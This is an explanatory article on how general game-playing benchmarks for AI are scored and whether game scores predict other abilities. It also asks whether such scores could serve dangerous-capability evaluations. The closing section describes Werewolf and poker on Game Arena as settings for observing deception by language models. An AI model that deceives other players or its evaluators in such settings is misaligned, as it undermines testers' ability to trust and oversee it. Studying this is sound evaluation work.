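| Rules | Given in GDL | Hidden | Hidden, but with a simulator | Hidden | Partly given in a short description |
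| Who makes the games | The organisers | Console game companies | The organisers | The foundation's studio | Commercial developers, then a model and people who rebuild them |
| How the games stay new | Players first see them when the match starts | They don't, because the set is fixed and public | Secret sets decide the ranking | 110 of 135 games are unpublished | 90 of 100 games are private, and app charts supply more |
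| Preparation allowed | Minutes with the rules | Weeks to years of practice on the same game | One second per game, plus ten public games for developers | 25 public games for developers | Ten public games for developers |
| Limited resource | Thinking time | Usually practice | Thinking time | Actions | Game time |
| Compared with | Other entrants | Random play and a human tester | Other entrants | Median of the people who completed the level | Median of everyone who played |
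| How scores combine | Payoffs, then knockout matches | Average percentage of human level, or number of games above it | Points for rank in each game, added up | Arithmetic mean over games | Geometric mean over games |

All five use many games and allow no human help during play, but none scores transfer from one game to another. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest by rewarding transfer within a game, since its later levels build on the earlier ones and count for more.

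The resource that a test limits can determine which systems do well. Agent57's 41 years of practice at Skiing were acceptable in Atari, but an agent that learned so slowly would score almost nothing in a test that counts every action. Winning a contest, unlike doing well in the other tests, shows only that a program was better than that year's entrants, who may all have been far below or far above human level.

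### Two agents, four games

Suppose that two agents play four games. Agent A scores 100%, 100%, 1% and 1% of human level, and agent B scores 30% in every game. Which agent did better depends on how one combines the scores:

| Method | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | 30 | A |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 30 | B |
| Games above 25% | 2 | 4 | B |
| Games at 100% or more | 2 | 0 | A |
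| Games in which it beat the other agent | 2 | 2 | Tie |

The arithmetic mean lets a strong result in one game make up for a failure in another. The geometric mean mostly doesn't, but it is very sensitive to small differences between low scores. If A scored 10% instead of 1% in its two bad games, its geometric mean would rise from 10 to 31.6 and overtake B's, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 50.5 to 55.

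If generality is the range of tasks a system performs adequately, counting the games on which it scores above a threshold fits that definition best. But someone has to decide what score is adequate, and in this example B ranks higher at a threshold of 25% and A ranks higher at 100%.

Readers can easily miss such differences when one paper covers several benchmarks. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness for visual games, follows each benchmark's own rules, so it reports an arithmetic mean for ARC-AGI-3 and a geometric mean for AI GameStore. An agent with A's results would get 50.5 with the arithmetic mean and 10 with the geometric mean.

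### Copies of a game

If the designers add two copies of the first game, A's arithmetic mean rises from 50.5 to 67, while B's stays at 30. A's geometric mean rises from 10 to 21.5, and with four added copies it reaches 31.6 and passes B's. If the designers instead add three copies of the third game, A's arithmetic mean falls to 29.3, just below B's.

A real test is unlikely to include exact copies of a game, but it often includes games that need much the same skill. For example, AI GameStore emphasizes coordination, which helps a system with good timing far more than one that is good at working out rules.

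Deciding which abilities a test should cover before choosing the games can avoid an accidental mix. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) proposes this for text games whose scores depend on the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text. The paper notes that AI researchers have traditionally chosen games for social and historical reasons, such as a long history of human play. Stating the scope makes gaps and duplicates easier to spot, although choosing the scope still requires judgement.

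### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* to keep copies from affecting the result. The method sets the weight of each game through an imaginary contest between two players. One picks an agent to maximise the score, and the other picks a game to minimise it. Each player can assign probabilities to several options instead of choosing just one. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The game-picker's equilibrium probabilities become the weights of the games. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one with the most even probabilities.

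In the example, the agent-picker can guarantee a score of 30 by choosing B. The game-picker can hold A to 30 as well, by giving the first two games no more than 29.3% of the weight between them:

0.293 × 100 + 0.707 × 1 = 30

The most even weights within this limit are 14.6% for each of the first two games and 35.4% for each of the other two. With these weights, both agents average 30. If the designers add two copies of the first game, the four games that suit A still share 29.3% of the weight, and the agents still tie.

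Nash averaging compares games only by the agents' scores. The first two games in the example have identical scores, so the method treats them as copies of each other, even if one is chess and the other is a maze. A more varied group of agents might get different scores on the two games.

Adding an agent can also change the order of the others. Suppose agent C scores 1%, 1%, 100% and 100%. The game-picker's best choice is now to weight all four games equally, which gives A and C 50.5% each and B 30%. A was tied with B and now leads by 20.5 points, although their scores on the individual games haven't changed.

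*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two more objections. The final ranking may depend on only a few tasks even when data are plentiful, and the method cannot give important tasks more weight. The paper instead treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In the example the vote is 2–2, but copies of the first game would turn it into a 4–2 win for A, so voting brings back the problem that Nash averaging solves. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an extension of Nash averaging to contests with more than two players no longer guarantees that copies leave the result unchanged, and offers a general method that does.

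Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents in 54 Atari games, counting a human player as one of the agents. The human tied for first place with the best programs, although ordinary averages had suggested that programs were better than people. They concluded that the Atari set contained too many games that suited the programs of the time, which is a fair reading. Because Nash averaging gives more weight to games in which the leading agents are weakest, the tie mainly shows that people were still ahead in some games, not that people and programs were equally good overall.

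### Item response theory

An ordinary average also ignores how hard each game is. Item response theory, a group of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the games and the ability of the systems together. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a system succeeds at a game, θ is the system's ability, and *b* is the game's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, describes how sharply the game separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time when *a* is 1 and 95% when *a* is 3.

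These values are unknown at the start, so the software begins with a guess at each system's ability, such as its number of successes, and uses the guesses to estimate the values for the games. It then uses those values to improve the estimates of ability, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, applied this to about 40 learning methods in 49 Atari games and to 23 entries in the 2015 GVGAI contest. In Atari, they counted a score at or above human level as a success. They had to leave out eight games because every method had the same result. All the methods passed Krull and failed the other seven, including Montezuma's Revenge. Games like these can't help rank the methods, but a failure shared by every method is important evidence about how general the methods are.

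Four of the remaining 41 Atari games had negative discrimination, which means weaker methods tended to succeed more often than stronger ones. One was Tennis, where a program can avoid losing many points by never serving. Finding such games is probably the most practical use of this analysis, since a designer can then check whether the scoring is the cause.

The method changed the ranking less, putting the systems in almost the same order by estimated ability as by average score. The estimates also depend on the threshold for success, as the counts for A and B do, and they can change when new systems join the comparison. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that many small variations of one problem also distort the estimates.

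Another obstacle is the amount of data needed. A later paper co-written by both researchers gives a rule of thumb of at least 20 games and well over 200 systems. Their earlier study had far fewer systems, and AI GameStore's main experiment had seven. However, designers can reuse the values for the games from a previous study to place a single new system.

### Separating generality from ability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, that later paper, measure two things that an average mixes together. Capability is how far up the scale of difficulty a system gets. Generality is how consistently it succeeds at everything below that point. If ψ(h) is the system's average performance, from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty *h*, then

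capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √( 2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ² )

generality Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of performance against difficulty. A system that succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and at none beyond it has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. Failing easy tasks while solving harder ones increases the spread.

To apply this to A and B, suppose that each game covers one unit on a scale of difficulty from 0 to 4. B's performance is 0.3 throughout. A's result depends on whether the two games it plays well are the easy ones or the hard ones:

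| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if it is good at the two easiest games | 2.02 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| A, if it is good at the two hardest games | 2.02 | 2.82 | 0.35 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.83 | 0.55 |

The same set of scores can make system A come out as much more general than system B or as less general, depending on the choice of games, baseline and average. If A solves the easy games and fails the hard ones, it has reached the limit of its ability, but if it solves the hard games and fails the easy ones, it has probably specialised.

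This kind of generality is different from breadth. A system that does all of the easiest tasks and no others gets an infinite score, so the score means little unless the system's capability is reported with it. The measure also doesn't indicate whether the games are varied.

The main weakness of this generality measure in game tests is that it needs a scale of difficulty. For some puzzles, researchers can calculate difficulty from the puzzle itself, for example from the size of a maze and the number of steps needed to solve it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had no such scale for video games and derived difficulty from the players' results, so the measure depends on which players took part. On a version of the measure from −1 to 1, the GVGAI programs averaged 0.78, and the stronger programs were neither more nor less general than the weaker ones. The average is high partly because a game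 counts as easy when most of the programs do well at it.

### Which people, and how many

A percentage of human level also depends on which people set the baseline. Suppose the scores of A and B are percentages of what a typical novice achieves, and that experts score four times as much as novices in the first two games and the same as novices in the others. Measured against experts, A scores 25%, 25%, 1% and 1%, and B scores 7.5%, 7.5%, 30% and 30%. The arithmetic means are now 13% for A and 18.75% for B, so B ranks above A.

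The geometric means fall to 5 and 15, but B's is still three times A's. Changing the baseline multiplies both agents' scores in a game by the same factor, so it can't change their order under a geometric mean unless a score hits an upper or lower limit. This is a good reason to use a geometric mean when the human data are uncertain.

ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of the baseline player's action count to the agent's, which makes the choice of baseline matter more. The original baseline was the second-best player, and the new one is the median player. If they needed 20 and 30 actions for a level, an agent that took 40 would score 25% under the original baseline and 56% under the new one.

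Two baselines called "the human median" can also be calculated from different sets of players. AI GameStore's median includes people who did badly, while ARC-AGI-3's leaves out everyone who failed the level and can be based on as few as two results.

First-time players are the right comparison for a claim about how quickly a system learns, if they had the same information and a similar amount of time. A claim that a system has mastered a game needs a comparison with experts. The best human result shows what is possible, but it depends partly on luck and on how many people tried.

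Small groups of players make any baseline imprecise. AI GameStore had about ten players for each game. With ten randomly chosen players, the interval from the second-lowest score to the second-highest contains the true median with about 98% confidence. In a game where players' scores vary widely, a model's percentage could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### How many games

The number of games matters for the same reason. Ying and colleagues give separate results for their ten public games and for all 100, with 95% confidence intervals:

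| Model | Ten public games | All 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.7 (2.7 to 16.2) | 8.3 (5.9 to 11.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.9 (2.1 to 16.9) | 7.7 (5.5 to 10.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.0 (4.1 to 18.9) | 7.5 (5.4 to 10.3) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on the public games and GPT-5.2 leads on the full set, but the intervals overlap so much that neither lead is good evidence of a real difference. The upper limit for GPT-5.2 is six times the lower limit with ten games and about twice the lower limit with 100. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

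Adding more games of the same kind makes a score more precise but not broader. Testing a model on a thousand casual phone games would give a very narrow confidence interval for its performance on such games, but wouldn't measure how well it plays a long strategy game.

Testing only some of the games can also change what a score means. *Schema* (2026) reports its main ARC-AGI-3 result on all 25 public games, but compares variants of its agent on the ten that took people the most actions. This is a sensible way to save money, and the paper states it clearly, but a score on those ten games can't be compared with a score on all 25.

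### What a reported score must state

The most useful thing a report can include is a table of scores for every game, because readers can then apply another average or threshold themselves. To support a claim about generality, it should also state:

- how many games there were, what larger class they represent, how the testers chose them and whether they left any out;
- whether the developers could see the games or close relatives of them, and what is known about the system's training on similar games;
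- what information the player received, such as the rules, a simulator or a list of legal moves;
- the harness, tools and reasoning effort;
- which resources the test limited and how much the system used of the others, including computing time and money;
- how many attempts the system had at each game, and whether the score is the average or the best of them;
- who the human players were, how many played each game, how much time and practice they had, and whether the baseline includes those who failed;
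- the full scoring formula, with any thresholds, caps and minimum scores;
- the versions of the scoring rules and the games, since the changelog in which ARC Prize announced its new baseline also lists new versions of more than a dozen games;
- a confidence interval, and whether it covers the choice of games, the variation between runs and the small number of human players;
- for a claim about learning, scores after several different amounts of practice, as Ying and colleagues recommended in 2025.

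## Whether game scores predict ability outside games

A game score helps someone choose a model for office work only if it has predictive validity, meaning that it predicts how well the model will do at tasks outside the test.

To show that game scores predict ability outside games, researchers need scores from many systems, because the rankings of a few models can easily agree by chance. They also need a measure of performance outside games and a forecast recorded before the results are known, since it is easy to find a later result that fits past scores. For example, they could test 30 models on hidden games, publish a forecast of how many software jobs each will complete, and then assign the jobs. The forecast should also beat a simpler one based on release dates, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Nobody appears to have run such a trial for any of the main game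 tests.

### A model that solved an open problem and did badly at games

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like a counterexample to the idea that game scores predict other abilities. OpenAI reported that Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks, yet its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%.

A poor setup explains much of this. On the public games, OpenAI's two memory settings closed about 72% of the gap between Sol and the average human tester. But very few people could settle an open conjecture, so it is still surprising that Sol did worse than an average person at the games.

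Mathematical and game-playing ability may be separate in these models. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models can automate work where they have enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both conditions, but models have little relevant knowledge to use in an unfamiliar game. If the paper is right, training could make a model excellent at proofs without teaching it to learn new games. Any separation is unlikely to be permanent, since OpenAI announced that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. However, OpenAI could have improved the two abilities by separate means.

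ARC-AGI-3 may also test something research mathematics doesn't need. A mathematician starts from a stated problem, can fail repeatedly without penalty and can check a proof at the end. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the goal, and every wasted action lowers the score. The comparison also sets Sol's best result in mathematics against its average result in games.

Giving Sol the written rules of the games would help decide between the last two explanations. If its score then rose to the human level, the missing ability would be exploration, which it did not need for mathematics. OpenAI did not report such an experiment. The setup seems to be the largest cause, and the different demands of the two tasks probably account for much of the rest. Anyone who used the official score in July to judge Sol's mathematics would have been badly wrong.

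### ARC Prize's claim about its earlier tests

ARC Prize makes a stronger claim for the static puzzles that came before its games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark of its time that showed precisely when reasoning models arrived, and progress on ARC-AGI-2 matched the rise of useful coding agents in 2025.

Language models improved on most tests between 2019 and 2024 as developers made them larger, but they continued to do badly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and this way of building models proved important far beyond puzzles. ARC-AGI-1 therefore helped distinguish this kind of progress from the gains that came with size.

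But ARC Prize drew the connection afterwards, from only two events. The scores also came out at the same time as the new models, so they were more a sign that a change had happened than a forecast of one. The evidence for coding agents is weaker, since scores rose on many benchmarks in 2025 and ARC Prize itself believes that developers had trained their models on many similar puzzles.

The score also means different things for different kinds of system. In the 2024 contest, entries that kept training on the test puzzles reached 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 using a small 4-billion-parameter model and a large supply of artificial puzzles. Neither score gives much reason to expect that the system could write software.

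Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize made one forecast about the test itself. It expected that AI would still need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra instead used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline.

### Comparing games with other benchmarks

Hu and colleagues compared eight models' results on lmgame-Bench with their results on 20 other benchmarks. The models' ranking in Sokoban was close to their rankings in mathematics and coding. Their ranking in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game with a lot of dialogue, resembled their ranking on a language test. The researchers left *Super Mario Bros.* out of the comparison because its scores varied too much from run to run.

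These patterns are plausible, but eight models are too few to establish them. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, and about five of those would be significant at the usual 5% level even if game scores were unrelated to benchmark scores.

Hu and colleagues also tried to reproduce each game's ranking of the models from their scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between the reproduced and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.86 for Candy Crush, but only 0.30 for *Super Mario Bros.* and 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048.

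The high correlations are weak evidence because they come from fitting five explanatory variables to only eight models. An ordinary regression of that size on random numbers has an expected R² of 5/7, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Hu and colleagues' weights are all zero or positive, and such a restriction would lower this figure somewhat. The correlation for 2048 may be low because, even with the full harness, most models did only slightly better there than random play. The analysis also estimates game results from other benchmarks, whereas a tester needs to estimate other abilities from game results.

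### One common factor

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on many others. Factor analysis measures this pattern by estimating a few hidden quantities that could account for a table of scores. If one factor explains 75% of the variance, a single number for each model accounts for three quarters of the variation in the scores.

Studies disagree on how many factors underlie language models' benchmark scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that this analysis covered only 29 models, and describes another analysis with two factors, one of which affected every benchmark and explained 65.6% of the variance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fitted its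 data, although tests with similar content had something in common beyond that factor.

Later studies point more strongly to a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor explained 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% usually attributed to general intelligence in people. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of short programs and a test of difficult general knowledge. This doesn't contradict the 90% figure, because the knowledge test was not among the five benchmarks and the correlation may come from as few as five models.

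A strong common factor can appear even when one test is useless for choosing between current models. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 10 | 20 |
| Old model B | 20 | 10 |
| New model C | 80 | 90 |
| New model D | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between game and mathematics scores is 0.96. But within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at games. Ranking the models by game score would put C above A, as their release dates already suggest, but would put C and D in the wrong order for mathematics.

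Real models of the same generation can also rank differently overall than they do on a particular skill. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and 164 on software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and 167.

If game scores closely follow the common factor, they will predict other abilities, but so will any cheaper benchmark that follows it equally well. If they don't, they may measure an ability that other tests miss, but then those tests can't show that it matters outside games. Researchers would need tasks outside games that depend on that ability, such as learning to use unfamiliar software without a manual.

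### Forecasting from what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, argue that an average score is the wrong starting point. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition doesn't show which problems it will solve, and it is a poor guide even to its results in other competitions. Their method works as follows:

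1. A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, social understanding and several kinds of knowledge. The levels run from 0 to "5 or above", with written descriptions and examples for each.
2. The researchers run the model they want to assess on a collection of 16,108 rated questions and find the level it can handle on each scale.
3. They train a separate program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model will answer it correctly.

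Suppose there were only four scales and a model's abilities on them were 1, 2, 4 and 2. The model would probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task requires level 4 on the second scale and the model only reaches level 2. Its average ability of 2.25 would not show this.

The researchers tested the method on 15 models and 63 tasks. Its forecasts were better than those of programs trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for tasks and benchmarks left out of training. Because it included these unseen tasks, this is closer to a real test of prediction than the correlations are.

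Zhou and colleagues used ordinary benchmark questions, not games, and left interactive tests for later. In a game, one early mistake can change every later situation, so a forecast for single decisions may not hold for the whole game. Researchers could start by using AI GameStore's ability ratings to forecast a model's results on games it has not played and on work that requires similar abilities.

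### Similar benchmark results, different work

Epoch AI has compared its index with work its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, which require a model to gather context and use tools. The leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%.

The results were different a month later with the next models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 outscored GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 percentage points, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

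ARC-AGI-3 would have given different forecasts for this pair depending on the harness. The two models score nearly the same with the Provider Adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores clearly higher with the Standard harness, as it does on Epoch AI's work tasks. Keeping good notes may help with both the games and the work, but the agreement could also be chance, since a random guess would get the order right half the time. There were also only 11 work tasks in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a few of them can change the average a lot.

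Mantell and Stewart also describe how quickly models can master a game while still finding work outside games difficult. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Hong and colleagues suggest some general reasons for such gaps: benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test. Games are particularly easy to grade because the software records who won, whereas there is no equally simple rule for judging a research plan.

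### Whether practice on games improves other abilities

Whether game scores predict other abilities is a separate question from whether training on games improves those abilities. Basketball skill predicts height to some extent, but practice doesn't make anyone taller. To test whether training helps, researchers have to train a model on games and compare it with a similar model that had different training or none.

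Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, and the only reward was for the result of the game. The researchers then tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. As a control, they trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model. These are the average scores:

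| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models that gained 8 to 10.5 points were base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the base models' gains may therefore have come from learning to reason in steps and answer properly, which any suitable training could teach. The game results fit this explanation. The smaller Qwen base model won 18.7% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 59.5% afterwards, but an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%.

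In other controls, training against random players did not improve reasoning, and training against a fixed model helped less than self-play. Practising the answer format alone was therefore probably not enough. But the main comparison doesn't include a model given the same amount of training on mathematics, so it can't show whether games are better practice than ordinary problems.

*Stratagem* (2026), which builds on this work, points out that rewards for winning can teach facts such as "King beats Queen" that are useless outside the game. It adds a reward for reasoning that looks transferable and reports gains in mathematics and coding.

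Hu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions, on a small version of Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris. Blocksworld is a planning problem about stacking blocks, BIRD tests database queries, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, training size | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
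| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Sokoban practice more than tripled the score on the two-dimensional version of Blocksworld but did not raise the score on the text version. This suggests that the model became better at reading grids rather than at planning in general. Better grid reading does not easily explain the gain on WebShop, which has no grid. That gain may come from practice at acting over several turns. Scores on school mathematics did not improve, and scores on database queries fell. Sokoban practice also helped with Tetris more than Tetris practice helped with Sokoban.

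The best-controlled experiment is more recent. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same method, one each on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems and 100 coding problems. They then tested all three, along with the original, on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and short reasoning tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
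|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.04% |
| Coding | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The game-trained model's improvement over the original model is fairly convincing. About a quarter of the test consisted of games, but in a run with a shorter limit on answers, the model also gained 9.6 points on the other tasks. Its lead over the mathematics-trained model is only 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. This interval accounts for random variation in testing but not in training, and each kind of training was run only once. The mathematics and coding runs also reused fixed problems, while the games kept producing new situations, so the extra variety could explain the lead.

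Training on games did not improve the model's scores on every test. Its score on competition mathematics went from 78.55% to 78.42%. On two tests of repairing real software, its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on the other, but either change could be due to chance.

Training on logic puzzles can improve a model's score in hard mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters received additional training only on puzzles whose solutions must satisfy a set of conditions. The share of problems it solved on a difficult mathematics test rose from 16% to 36%. But the test counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct, so the model may still fail most attempts at the problems it solved. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of such transfer as "actively debated".

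All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that top the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Leading models have already had extensive training in reasoning, and DeepSeek's model improved only slightly in the SPIRAL experiment, which suggests that training on simple games would help them little.

Training on games can also make game scores less accurate predictors of other abilities. After training on Tetris, Hu and colleagues' model scored more than five times as high at the game but did not improve in mathematics. Even if Tetris scores accurately predicted mathematical ability in models without such training, they would greatly overestimate this model's ability.

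## Use in dangerous-capability and generality evaluations

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could help someone cause serious harm. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for one such ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a protected computer network. General game tests don't measure these abilities, but they might stand in for a dangerous skill, give early warning that fuller testing is needed, provide a harmless setting for observing deception, or help check whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance. Regulators have the separate problem of deciding which models count as general, and developers have begun to discuss limits on how capable any model should become.

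### Thresholds in the companies' frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that name the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for such an ability, in which two groups of novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, one with access to the model and one without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

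OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
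| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets levels in the same three areas. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but none for cyberattack skills, which Anthropic only monitored.

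Each of these thresholds describes a model's help with a real activity, often compared with what people could do without the model. None refers to games, and it is not obvious how a game score could be used in such a comparison.

Companies use game results to present a model's general ability, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview also include a measure of general ability. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this measure uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score, even if a model has not taken every test. A game benchmark could be included and would then affect the estimate of overall progress, but any decision about biological risk would still depend on tests of biology.

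### Games as a substitute for a dangerous skill

General game playing is least suited to evaluating dangerous capabilities in biology. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out everything a player would learn at school, while someone trying to make a pathogen needs to know which steps usually fail and how to recognise the failure. Such games would score near the bottom of Zhou and colleagues' scales for knowledge demands, so they can't show whether a model has the knowledge that a dangerous task requires.

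Language models may already know a great deal of biology but lack the ability to work out what went wrong in an unfamiliar laboratory. A game with hidden rules tests a similar ability, but it responds to every action immediately and consistently, whereas a failed experiment may leave only a cloudy tube with a dozen possible causes. If troubleshooting is the missing ability, realistic laboratory problems would measure it more directly.

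Breaking into a computer system is somewhat like playing a game whose rules are hidden. The attacker tries actions, sees partial results and gradually works out how the system behaves. Still, many attacks depend on knowing particular programs and their flaws. Security testers already use a game called capture the flag, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It is informative because players use real attack techniques, so it tests the dangerous skill directly.

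AI research is the closest match to these games, since a researcher also forms hypotheses, chooses experiments and revises a model of what is going on. Yet ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. Researchers choose their own goals and may not know for months whether they chose well. Epoch AI's trials of models on its own staff's work come closer to what the thresholds describe. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short in those trials, although it scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter.

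### Games as an early warning

General game playing tests could more easily serve as an early warning of dangerous abilities than as a substitute for testing those abilities directly. For a warning, scores only have to rise before the abilities appear, so that evaluators know when to test more thoroughly.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September 2026 was obvious, and ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra as "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do. But the games gave no advance notice of the model's strong results in computer security, because OpenAI announced those results at the same time. A warning based on the official score would also have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's ability in mathematics.

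A developer could get earlier notice by testing a model on games while it is still being trained. Each test costs tens of thousands of dollars, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The developer would need its own secret games, because ARC Prize's semi-private set would soon lose its value if companies could use it at every stage of training.

A low game-playing score does not show that a model is safe. Suppose that 8 of 40 new models have some dangerous ability, and that 6 of those 8 score above a chosen threshold, along with 8 of the 32 harmless models. Of the 26 models below the threshold, 2 are dangerous. A low score therefore reduces the chance of danger from 20% to about 8%, which is still far too high if the danger is a biological weapon. A developer can reasonably run extra tests on high-scoring models, but should still run all the usual tests on the others.

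Saturation is another difficulty, as GPT-6 Astra came close to the top of the ARC-AGI-3 scale less than six months after the test was released. The successor test is not due until early 2027, and until then a warning system that relies on Provider Adapter scores can't detect further progress. A new test would leave room for scores to rise, but it would have no history linking those scores to dangerous abilities.

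Item response theory offers a partial remedy, because it uses the results of models that take both the old test and the new one to place the two tests on a common scale. This works only if some of those models have middling scores on each test. Developers would therefore have to prepare the new test early and keep older models available to take it.

### Werewolf, poker and the observation of deception

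In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened Game Arena, a public platform where language models play games against one another. It began with a chess tournament for eight models. The models received each position as text, without a list of legal moves or help from a chess program, and forfeited the game if they hadn't produced a legal move after three retries. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final.

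In February 2026 Google DeepMind added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves who know one another and the rest are villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a player to eliminate, and each day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote one player out. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. The models play Werewolf entirely in ordinary language.

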